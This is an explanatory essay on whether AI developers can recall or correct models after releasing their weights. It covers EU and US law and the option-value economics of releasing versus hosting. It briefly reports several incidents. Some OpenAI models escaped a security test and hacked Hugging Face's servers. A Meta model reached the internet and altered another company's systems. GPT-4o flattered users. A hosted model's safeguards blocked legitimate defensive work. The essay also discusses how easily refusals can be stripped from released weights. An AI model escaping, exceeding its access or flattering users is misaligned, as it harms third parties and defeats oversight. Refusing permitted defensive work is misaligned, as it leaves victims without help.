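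The AI Act defines these terms in *Article 3*, which the AI Act Service Desk reproduces on a European Commission website. A recall is any measure "aiming to achieve" the return of an AI system to its provider, its removal from service or the disabling of its use. A withdrawal is any measure aiming to stop a system in the supply chain from being made available on the market. The provider is whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name, even for free.

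The definition of a recall refers to "aiming" to end a system's use, so a developer of released weights can meet that part of it by taking down the file, publishing a warning and asking other sites to delete their copies, even if thousands of copies survive. The definition also covers only systems made available to "deployers", which excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, such as a hobbyist with a copy at home. Similarly, making a system available on the market means supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, so the definition of withdrawal may not cover someone who reuploads a model as a hobby.

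### High-risk systems

Under Article 20 of the AI Act, a provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, "as appropriate". It must also inform distributors and, where applicable, deployers. A company that hosts a tool for screening job applicants can do any of these within a day. A company that has released the tool as a download can publish a correction, stop supplying the old version and write to the customers it knows about. Regulators may accept that as appropriate, but nobody can be sure before the duty applies.

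The developer of the weights often won't be the provider of the high-risk system. A software company that builds a screening tool on a downloaded model is the provider of that tool and has to correct it. This is a sensible place to put the duty because the company can replace the model in its own product, although it may need to know what is wrong with the model.

The European Union's Omnibus partly deals with this problem. If one company turns another's AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider is no longer responsible for it as provider but must help the new provider, for example by disclosing known limitations and failures. The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one, and a sentence in the documentation may be enough.

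A high-risk system lawfully put on the market before the relevant date is exempt from the high-risk duties unless its provider later makes significant changes to the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they haven't changed. The exemption could discourage thorough repairs, because a provider that significantly redesigns an old system to remove a flaw then has to comply with all the duties. A small patch presumably wouldn't count as a significant change, but retraining a model might.

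### General-purpose models

General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, can do many different tasks. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93* lets the Commission request that a provider restrict the supply of such a model, withdraw it or recall it where "necessary and appropriate". In practice, providers have to comply, because the Commission can fine a provider that ignores the request up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine would be €300 million.

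The Commission can first evaluate the model. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 92*, it can appoint independent experts and request access to the model through an API or its source code. Released weights make this easier because the experts can download the model. The Commission can also start a structured dialogue with the provider. If the model has systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the EU, and the provider then offers commitments to reduce that risk, the Commission can make them binding.

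This power also covers models that are given away. The European Commission's published answers about the Act say that a provider can supply a model free of charge and can be based outside the EU. The Act exempts many open-source models from some documentation duties, but it doesn't exempt models with systemic risk.

It is unclear what recalling a released model would require, because the Act defines recall for AI systems, such as chatbots or screening tools, but not for models. If the same definition applies, the developer must make a serious attempt to get people to stop using the model. If a recall requires that people actually stop, a developer of popular weights can't comply. The first reading is more plausible, partly because EU law requires official measures to be proportionate, and it would be hard to defend fining a developer for failing to do the impossible. Fining a developer for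 leaving the file on its own page would be much easier to justify.

Derivative models may also fall outside the Commission's recall power. Under guidelines that the Commission published in July 2025, someone who modifies a general-purpose model generally becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Most derivatives take far less, so although the Commission could ask the original developer to recall its model, there may be no provider to ask about the derivative.

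Özcan and colleagues explain that the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models takes the difficulty into account by encouraging developers of open-weight models to focus on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to users.

The Commission has stronger powers over finished products. Under the Omnibus, its AI Office supervises most AI systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, such as ChatGPT. The office can order corrections or a recall and impose daily penalties of up to 5 percent of the company's average daily income or turnover until the company complies. It also has the general powers of EU product regulators, including the power to make websites remove content about a dangerous product if nothing else would eliminate a serious risk. This power could help the office act against a site that hosts copies of a model, but not against copies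 on people's own computers.

### The ban on sexual deepfakes

The AI Act's new ban on sexual deepfakes treats hosted and released systems differently. It covers systems meant to produce child abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. It also covers a general image generator if such output is foreseeable and reproducible without significant technical changes, and the generator lacks reasonable safeguards to prevent that output and correct misuse.

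The European Union's explanation of the ban distinguishes providers by how much control they keep. Those "retaining effective control", for example through a web interface, could be expected to follow up and report cases of misuse. When users get around the safeguards, corrections have to be reasonable given the provider's method of distribution, "such as open-source releases".

Suppose one company hosts an image generator and another has released the weights of its own, and both learn that users have found a way to make the generators undress people in photographs. The company hosting its generator can block the method the same day, and regulators would expect it to. The company that released its weights can only publish a corrected version, so regulators can reasonably demand less of it.

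Releasing the weights doesn't remove the duty to prevent such images. The law's examples of suitable safeguards include cleaning the training data and training the model to refuse, both of which a developer can do before release. Regulators could even require stronger safeguards for released weights, on the grounds that later corrections will reach few copies. But the ban wouldn't cover what users do after a "significant technical modification", and a developer might argue that removing refusals requires one. How regulators interpret that phrase will matter a great deal, since removing refusals can take only minutes.

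### Security updates

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Cyber Resilience Act, requires makers to keep patching their software and connected devices after sale. They must fix security flaws for at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time. Updates must be free and stay available for at least ten years. Where it makes sense for the product, security updates must install automatically by default, but users must be able to postpone them or turn them off.

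If attackers are exploiting a flaw, the maker has 24 hours to send the authorities an early warning and 72 hours to send more detail. It must also inform affected users. A maker that has reason to believe its product doesn't meet the security requirements must correct it immediately, or withdraw or recall it where appropriate. These rules would have helped with phones and routers whose makers stop sending updates.

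How far the Act applies to AI models is debatable. It defines software as computer code, and a weights file is a list of numbers, so the file on its own may not qualify, though an app that includes a model would. The Act also covers servers that an app needs to work, but generally not a service that people use only through a website. Because the Act deals with security, it might apply to a flaw that let attackers steal a user's data, but not to one that made a medical model recommend the wrong dose.

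Even where the Act applies, two of its rules fit models poorly. The first is that makers should release security updates separately from new features where technically feasible, so that users can install a fix without other changes. This is hard with a model because the same weights produce all its behaviour. The second is that a maker may patch only its latest version, provided users of older versions can move to it without paying for the software or for new hardware. A developer whose new model needs twice as much memory might therefore have to keep patching the old one.

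Much open-source software is exempt from the Act. The European Union bases the exemption on whether the supplier makes money from the software, not on whether the supplier can still reach the copies. Publishing free software without monetising it isn't a commercial activity under the Act, and volunteers who contribute code to someone else's project have no duties. A company that gives software away to sell other services through it can still be covered by the Act. The exemption also requires a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the software freely, so a model with restrictions on its use may not qualify.

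Under the Act, a company that builds open-source code into a commercial product must also fix flaws in that code, report them to its maintainers and share any fix it writes. Vendors that used Log4j would have had to patch their own products under this rule. Foundations that support open-source projects have lighter duties, such as having a security policy and cooperating with the authorities. Most of the work therefore falls on companies that sell products. This makes sense as long as they know which components they have used, so the Act requires them to keep a list of at least the main ones.

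### Liability for missing updates

The EU's Product Liability Directive (Directive (EU) 2024/2853) lets individuals claim compensation for harm from a defective product without proving that the maker was negligent. It covers software, including AI, whether people run it themselves or use it over a network. Individuals can claim for death, injury, damage to property and the loss of private data. Businesses cannot claim, so Delta Air Lines, for example, could not have used the directive against CrowdStrike.

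A maker can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it sold the product. The directive removes this defence if the defect comes from a software update, or the lack of an update needed for safety, that was within the maker's control. The directive doesn't itself require makers to provide updates, but a maker that could have sent a safety patch and didn't may have to pay for the resulting harm.

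The maker is not liable in this way if the owner fails to install an update that the maker supplied. The operator of a hosted model can't use that argument, because the user has nothing to install. A developer of released weights can publish a corrected file and leave it to those who hold copies to install it.

It is unclear whether a developer still controls a model after releasing its weights. The directive counts the ability to supply updates as control, and the developer can still publish a new version. On that reading, the developer couldn't ignore a dangerous fault just because people had downloaded the model. But a court might decide that a developer that can't change existing copies has no control over them.

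The difference could decide a case. Suppose a developer releases a medical model in 2027, and in 2029 researchers discover a fault that nobody could have found earlier. In most EU countries, makers can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available while the product was under the maker's control. If the developer lost control in 2027, it has a good defence. If it hosted the model until 2029, it could have corrected the fault once it was known and would have trouble explaining why it didn't.

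The directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. But a company that puts such software in its product is liable for the product as a whole. An injured patient could therefore claim compensation from the firm that sold a diagnostic tool, even if the fault was in a free model the tool used.

### The United States

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to be able to promptly shut down large AI models, mainly those that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would also have had to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, arguing that it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them.

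The first version of SB 1047 defined a full shutdown as covering all copies of a model. Critics objected that this would make releasing weights impossible, since no developer could guarantee that every copy would be shut down. The final version covered only training and the models and derivatives that the developer controlled. The bill would also have required companies that rented out large amounts of computing power to have a way to shut down the machines a customer was using to run models. That could have stopped some copies the developer couldn't reach, but not those on privately owned computers.

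The state laws that followed require disclosure instead. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, release a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at immediate risk. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Neither law requires developers to be able to switch a model off, so a developer that releases weights can comply, although it may not hear about incidents on other people's computers.

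The federal government began a voluntary safety review of advanced models in 2026 but has disclosed little about it. MacCarthy reports that the review "apparently" excludes open-weight models, after a campaign by the chip maker Nvidia and a group representing small technology companies. He considers the review voluntary in name only for developers of other models, because a company that refuses could face export controls.

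MacCarthy argues against the exemption by comparing two versions of a Meta model. The first, Muse Spark 1.1, was available only through an API. During a security test, a contractor's mistake let it reach the internet, and it altered another company's systems. Meta planned to release the weights of the next version, which he says would exempt that version from the review. Testing before release would work the same way for both versions, so the difficulty of recalling weights is no reason to skip it. The case for an exemption is stronger for rules that apply after release.

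US export controls, which the government used against Fable 5, are similarly limited because they generally don't cover software and technology that the owner has already published. A January 2025 rule on exporting the weights of advanced AI models also exempted published weights. The Trump administration dropped that rule in May 2025.

### Less control, fewer duties

Many of these rules demand the most from whoever can still change or stop the product. This makes sense because punishing someone for a copy they can't reach doesn't correct the copy. But a developer can then reduce its future duties by releasing the weights. While it hosts a model, regulators can expect it to monitor misuse, fix faults and shut the model down. Once people have downloaded the weights, regulators can demand little more than warnings, a corrected file and an end to further supply.

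After they sell a car, US law still requires car makers to look for the owner and pay for the repair if the car is recalled, which is realistic because states keep registers of car owners. Lawmakers could similarly require AI developers to prepare for corrections before they release model weights, for example by setting up a public register of known faults and promising to publish fixes for several years. They could also ban companies from hosting or renting out access to a recalled model, just as the law bans the sale of recalled household goods, since those companies still control their own copies.

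## How much should the lack of a recall count against releasing weights?

A developer needs better evidence of a model's safety before releasing its weights than before hosting it, because nobody can recall released weights. The lack of a recall adds little risk if people can already get the same help from another model or a search engine. It matters most for a model that could help someone cause a disaster and is more capable than anything already available for download.

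### The argument for more caution

The argument runs as follows:

1. People discover some of a model's dangers only after its release.
2. If the developer hosts the model, it can then correct or withdraw it, which prevents much of the harm.
3. If the developer has released the weights, it can't do this for the copies people have downloaded.
4. The developer therefore needs stronger evidence of safety to release the weights than to host the model.

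The conclusion only compares releasing a model's weights with hosting it, so a model may still be too dangerous to host or safe enough to release.

Both sides of the debate accept that developers can't recall weights. Buytaert, who favours open weights, writes on dri.es that this is the strongest argument for restricting a release. In Nvidia's open letter against restrictions, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), 25 companies and organisations concede that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse".

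There is also good evidence that people discover some dangers only after a model's release. OpenAI recognised GPT-4o's flattery, and Amazon's researchers found the way around Fable 5's safeguards, after the public had begun using those models. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) warns that the evidence for restricting weights may emerge only after developers have released models with dangerous abilities. Better testing can make late discoveries rarer but can't rule them out.

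The main disagreements are about how much harm a developer can prevent by hosting a model, what people lose if the developer withholds the weights, and which side has to prove its case.

### Option value

The reasoning comes from environmental economics. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that uncertainty about an activity's environmental costs can reduce its net benefits and so justify restricting it. Suppose a government floods a valley for a dam and later learns that a valuable plant grew only there. It can't get the plant back, but if it had waited a year, it could still have built the dam. Economists call the value of being able to decide later with better information the option value. An analysis that compares only building now with never building leaves out this value.

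Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, restate the model with two periods. Let *B* be the benefit of acting in the first period, *q* the chance that the action turns out to be harmful in the second, and *L* the net loss in that case. Acting now is better than waiting only if

*B* > *q* × *L*

The second-period benefits of a harmless action don't appear in this rule, because someone who waits can still have them.

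The same rule can apply to a model's weights. Suppose releasing them would bring a benefit of 10 in the first year. After that, there is a 90 percent chance that the model proves harmless and brings another 100, and a 10 percent chance that it proves dangerous and causes a loss of 200.

- Release now: 10 + 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 200 = 80
- Never release: 0
- Wait a year and release only if the model proves harmless: 0.9 × 100 = 90

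Waiting is the best option, though releasing now is much better than never releasing. If the first-year benefit were more than 20 (0.1 × 200), the developer should release immediately. Fisher and Hanemann stress that Arrow and Fisher never claimed that irreversible actions are always wrong.

"Option value" can mean two amounts here. A developer that waited a year without learning anything would expect 70, so learning adds 20 to the value of waiting. This 20 is Arrow and Fisher's quasi-option value. Investment economists instead use the term for the net gain from waiting, which is 10 after subtracting the lost first-year benefit. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, explains how the two are related.

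Waiting has this value only if the developer learns something in the meantime. OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains that there is nothing to gain from delay if the uncertainty will be just as great afterwards. A developer that withholds its weights for a year and runs no tests has delayed the release for no benefit.

In law, Sunstein argues in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) that regulators who don't know how large or likely an irreversible harm is should pay for an option to prevent it later. But he points out in *Irreversibility* (2010) that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time doesn't run backwards. For weights, it is more useful to compare how many options each choice leaves open. Hosting leaves more, because the developer can still release the weights later but can't go back to only hosting the model after releasing them.

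Withholding weights can also have lasting effects. A company that builds its products around one hosted model for five years may find it very hard to leave. The OECD makes a similar point about climate policy, where money spent on cutting emissions can't be recovered, but warming that has already happened can no longer be prevented. A fair calculation has to include what people permanently lose from withholding weights as well as from releasing them.

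### A worked decision

Suppose a model has a 2 percent chance of containing a serious flaw that tests have missed, and the flaw would cause 1,000 units of harm if nobody responded. If the developer hosts the model, it can prevent 90 percent of that harm. If it has released the weights, it can prevent only 10 percent, by issuing warnings and a corrected file.

- Hosted: 0.02 × 1,000 × 0.1 = 2
- Released: 0.02 × 1,000 × 0.9 = 18

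Releasing the weights therefore has to bring more than 16 in extra benefit, compared with hosting the model. If the chance of a flaw is 1 percent, the expected losses are 1 and 9, and the bar falls to 8. In general, the bar is

*p* × *L* × (*h* − *r*)

where *p* is the chance of a flaw, *L* is the loss if nobody acts, and *h* and *r* are the shares of the loss that people can avoid if the model is hosted or released.

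| Situation | Chance of flaw | Avoidable if hosted | Avoidable if released | Extra benefit needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First example | 2% | 90% | 10% | 16 |
| Better testing before release | 1% | 90% | 10% | 8 |
| Developer notices the flaw late | 2% | 50% | 10% | 8 |
| Most holders install a correction | 2% | 90% | 80% | 2 |

All these numbers are invented, and nobody has reliable values for a real model. The chance of a flaw is especially hard to estimate because it covers only what the tests missed. The share avoidable through hosting depends on how soon the developer notices the flaw. OpenAI took days to notice GPT-4o's flattery and months to notice the goblins. The share avoidable after a release depends on how many holders of the weights want the flaw corrected.

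The benefits of releasing weights are no easier to measure. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of what open-weight models contribute to the economy. They infer a benefit from related research, such as a projection that open-source software will add about 2.2 percent to national incomes in the long run. That figure covers a huge amount of software, so it is little help in estimating the value of one more model.

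The calculation is least reliable for disasters. If the chance of losing 1,000,000 is 1 in 10,000, the bar is 80, but if the chance is 1 in 100,000, the bar is only 8. When the extra benefit is 40, two people who disagree only about which of these probabilities is right will reach opposite decisions, and no test can measure the probability.

Better estimates of ordinary costs and benefits may therefore matter more than the option value itself. The OECD describes a 2002 study of Costa Rican forests, which found that uncertainty justified preserving more forest, but that this mattered less than how the researchers valued the forest's benefits to other countries.

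### Existing tools and comparable models

One objection is that dangerous people already have other tools. NTIA therefore considers only marginal risk, the risk that open weights add to what exists. It counts a risk against a future release only if the risk is greater than that from

- a similar model whose weights the developer keeps private;
- other technology, such as search engines and smaller AI models;
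- open-weight models that people can already download.

The extra benefit needed to justify release can be much smaller when attackers have alternatives. If nine tenths of the harm in the example would happen anyway because attackers would use something else, the extra benefit needed falls from 16 to 1.6.

In July 2024 NTIA found that no model, open or closed, gave people more help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons than they could already get from the internet. Models have improved a great deal since then, so that finding can't settle a decision today. Buytaert wrote in July 2026 that he had seen no public evidence of an open-weight model making a catastrophe much easier to cause, but he thought this would happen eventually.

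Withholding weights also achieves less when comparable open models are available. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. An American developer that withheld a weaker model after that would have deprived its users of it while doing little to hinder attackers.

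If every developer compares its model only with the latest release, many small increases in risk can add up. If each of ten releases is 10 percent more dangerous than the one before, the last is about 2.6 times as dangerous as the starting model (1.1^10). OpenAI made this kind of comparison in 2025. It trained a copy of its open-weight model gpt-oss to perform malicious tasks, decided that the copy wasn't substantially more dangerous than existing models, and released gpt-oss. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) calls this standard a moving target. DeepSeek and Alibaba released similarly capable models within weeks of gpt-oss without publishing comparable tests.

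NTIA also says that the existence of equally unsafe models doesn't make it wise to distribute another. Regulators could compare each new model with those available on a fixed date to see how much the risk has gradually grown, although withholding the newest model still wouldn't remove the older ones.

### Failures of hosted models

Hosting preserves the developer's ability to correct a model only while the weights stay private. Nvidia and the other signatories point out that outsiders can breach closed models, and Mistral's leaked model is an example. If the weights in the worked decision have a 10 percent chance of leaking, and a leak is as bad as a release, the bar falls from 16 to 14.4. At 50 percent, it is still 8. The possibility of a leak weakens the case for hosting, but it would remove most of the difference only if the developer were very careless.

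Hosted models can also cause unintended harm, or refuse to help when someone needs them. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its most advanced models had escaped from a security test and hacked Hugging Face's servers. According to The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models*, Hugging Face tried to use a commercial hosted model to respond to the attack, but the model's safeguards blocked the work, so the company turned to GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. A developer of hosted models can exempt approved defenders from its filters, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5, but the victim of an attack may not have time to apply.

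The letter's other concern is that a few closed models would become single points of failure. CrowdStrike, whose update crashed 8.5 million computers, is one of the first 25 signatories. The government's suspension of Fable 5 showed that the failure need not be technical. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reads the letter as an attempt to prevent government limits on open weights and considers the concern reasonable after the suspension. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban*, notes that Anthropic made the same argument in June.

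These are good reasons to have capable open-weight models available, but weaker reasons to release every new one. A hospital that wants protection from a shutdown needs one model that can do its work, and the best existing open model may be good enough. If we count only the risk that a release adds to what already exists, we should count only the added benefit too. NTIA assesses marginal benefits as well as marginal risks.

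### Remedies outside the model

People can sometimes prevent harm from a dangerous model without correcting it. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) lists banks that block transactions, security companies that close holes in software, and suppliers that control the ingredients of weapons. If researchers discover in 2027 that a released model can design a toxin, laboratories that make DNA to order could start refusing to make the relevant sequences. In the formula, such measures increase *r*, which makes release easier to justify.

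How well this works depends on the field. Software vendors can patch the holes a model finds, but many customers will be slow to install the patches, as they were with Log4j. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worries more about biology. In a reply to the letter that Anthropic published on 27 July, he argues that attackers with a capable model might quickly turn a virus into a weapon, but defending people against it would take years even in the best case. His example is Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to produce Covid vaccines.

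Nvidia and the other signatories believe that wide access helps defenders find and fix weaknesses. Amodei thinks the opposite is at least as likely and wants models tested before release to settle the question. Tests would settle only part of it, because they can show whether a model helps someone plan an attack but not how fast vaccine makers or hospitals would respond.

### Positions on release

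The clearest disagreement is over what to do when nobody knows how dangerous a model is. Özcan and colleagues, of the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels research institute, want developers to release weights only if there is credible evidence that they can reduce the risks effectively. AI Frontiers argues for allowing releases by default and restricting them only if there is strong evidence of an unacceptable risk that cheaper measures can't reduce. When the evidence is poor, the weights stay private under the first rule but can be released under the second.

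Özcan and colleagues argue that the absence of a catastrophe so far doesn't prove safety. They also object to inconsistency between companies. Anthropic warned that its hosted model Claude Opus 4 might help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, while DeepSeek published the weights of R1, which did better than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure help with weapons, so R1 wasn't necessarily as dangerous. They propose tiers in which more capable models face stricter conditions, but the tiers depend on agreed tests and thresholds, which didn't exist when they wrote in 2025.

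AI Frontiers mainly warns of "digital feudalism", in which workers and small businesses have to rent AI from a handful of companies. It says that developers had shared more than 160,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models and 140,000 of Meta's Llama by August 2025. It also argues that vague liability rules favour closed models, because their developers can more easily show that they control them. However, much of its case against precaution relies on a claim, now over a year old, that the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages.

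NTIA took a position between these two in 2024. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out, and advised the government to monitor the risks and prepare to act. It suggested treating the capabilities of the best closed models as one warning sign, since open models are likely to match them within months or years. Using that delay as a warning period is sensible, but it works only if the government acts before the open version appears, because a release can't be reversed.

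The industry letter and Amodei's reply disagree less than the public argument suggested. The signatories oppose "premature restrictions" and want protections to follow "real and demonstrated harms". Amodei says Anthropic has never advocated a ban, and he calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argues that banning American businesses from using Chinese models wouldn't stop criminals or hostile governments. He wants compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and says China would have to take part for the tests to work.

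If the letter's standard treats a harm as "demonstrated" only after someone has suffered it, a restriction would come too late for the model that caused it. But the signatories also call for rigorous evaluation, so they may accept a test result as a demonstration.

| Position | Starting point | What would justify withholding weights |
|---|---|---|
| NTIA | Allow releases and monitor the risks | Evidence of a greater marginal risk |
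| Özcan and colleagues | Release in tiers | No credible evidence that safeguards are effective |
| AI Frontiers | Allow releases | Confident evidence of an unacceptable risk, with no cheaper remedy |
| Nvidia and other signatories | Avoid early restrictions | Not specified; protections should follow demonstrated harm |
| Amodei | Test all sufficiently capable models | Dangerous test results |
| Buytaert | Allow releases | Clear evidence that release makes catastrophe much easier and that blocking it would help |

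Both sides have commercial interests. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, while Anthropic sells access to hosted ones. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) describes Anthropic as the only leading AI developer that declined to sign the letter. Google and OpenAI signed a few days after it first appeared, although they also depend on selling access to closed models. The letter had 235 signatories by 2 August, according to Willison. These interests are a reason to check each side's claims, but they don't show which side is right.

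There is more agreement on testing. AI Frontiers would accept mandatory outside evaluations before release "if necessary", with developers documenting their decision. NTIA would support mandatory audits where appropriate. The dispute is mostly about what to do when a test result is unclear.

### Delayed release and staged access

A developer can delay release by hosting a model first, watching for problems and publishing the weights later. Suppose that releasing the weights in the worked decision would bring 40 in extra benefit, spread evenly over the two years before newer models replace the model. Suppose also that three months of hosting would reveal half of any serious flaws.

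- Release now: 40 − 18 = 22
- Host permanently: −2
- Host for three months, then release if no flaw appears: about 35 − 10 = 25

Delaying release by three months gives up 5 in benefit but reduces the expected loss from 18 to 10. Another three months would give up a further 5 and, if it revealed half of the remaining flaws, would reduce the expected loss by only about 4. The developer should therefore release the weights after the first three months rather than delay indefinitely.

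The calculation assumes that hosting reveals the relevant flaws. Users of a hosted model may notice that it gives wrong doses, but they can't find out how easily someone with the weights could remove its refusals. The developer can test that itself, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, or let outside researchers test it.

In staged access, the developer gives the weights to a small group, such as researchers, before deciding whether to publish them. NTIA notes that research on a model's effects on society can take weeks, months or sometimes years, so a stage that lasts a few days may reveal little. Özcan and colleagues suggest that developers might one day give the weights of some models only to verified users, for approved purposes.

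A developer can learn more from staged access than from hosting, but staged access carries a greater risk of losing the option to withhold the weights, as the LLaMA leak showed. If each recipient independently has a 1 percent chance of leaking the weights, the chance of a leak is about 10 percent with 10 recipients and 63 percent with 100. The developer can reduce this risk by having researchers retrain and test the model on the developer's computers instead of giving them a copy.

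Some information may still come only from a public release. Fisher and Hanemann consider a similar case, in which an oil company can't tell whether a site contains oil without drilling. If people can learn only by acting, the case for some early action is stronger. The company can drill one exploratory well without developing the whole coast, but a developer can't learn how strangers would misuse a model by publishing a small part of its weights. It can publish a smaller, weaker model and study what people do with it, although the results may not apply to a much more capable model.
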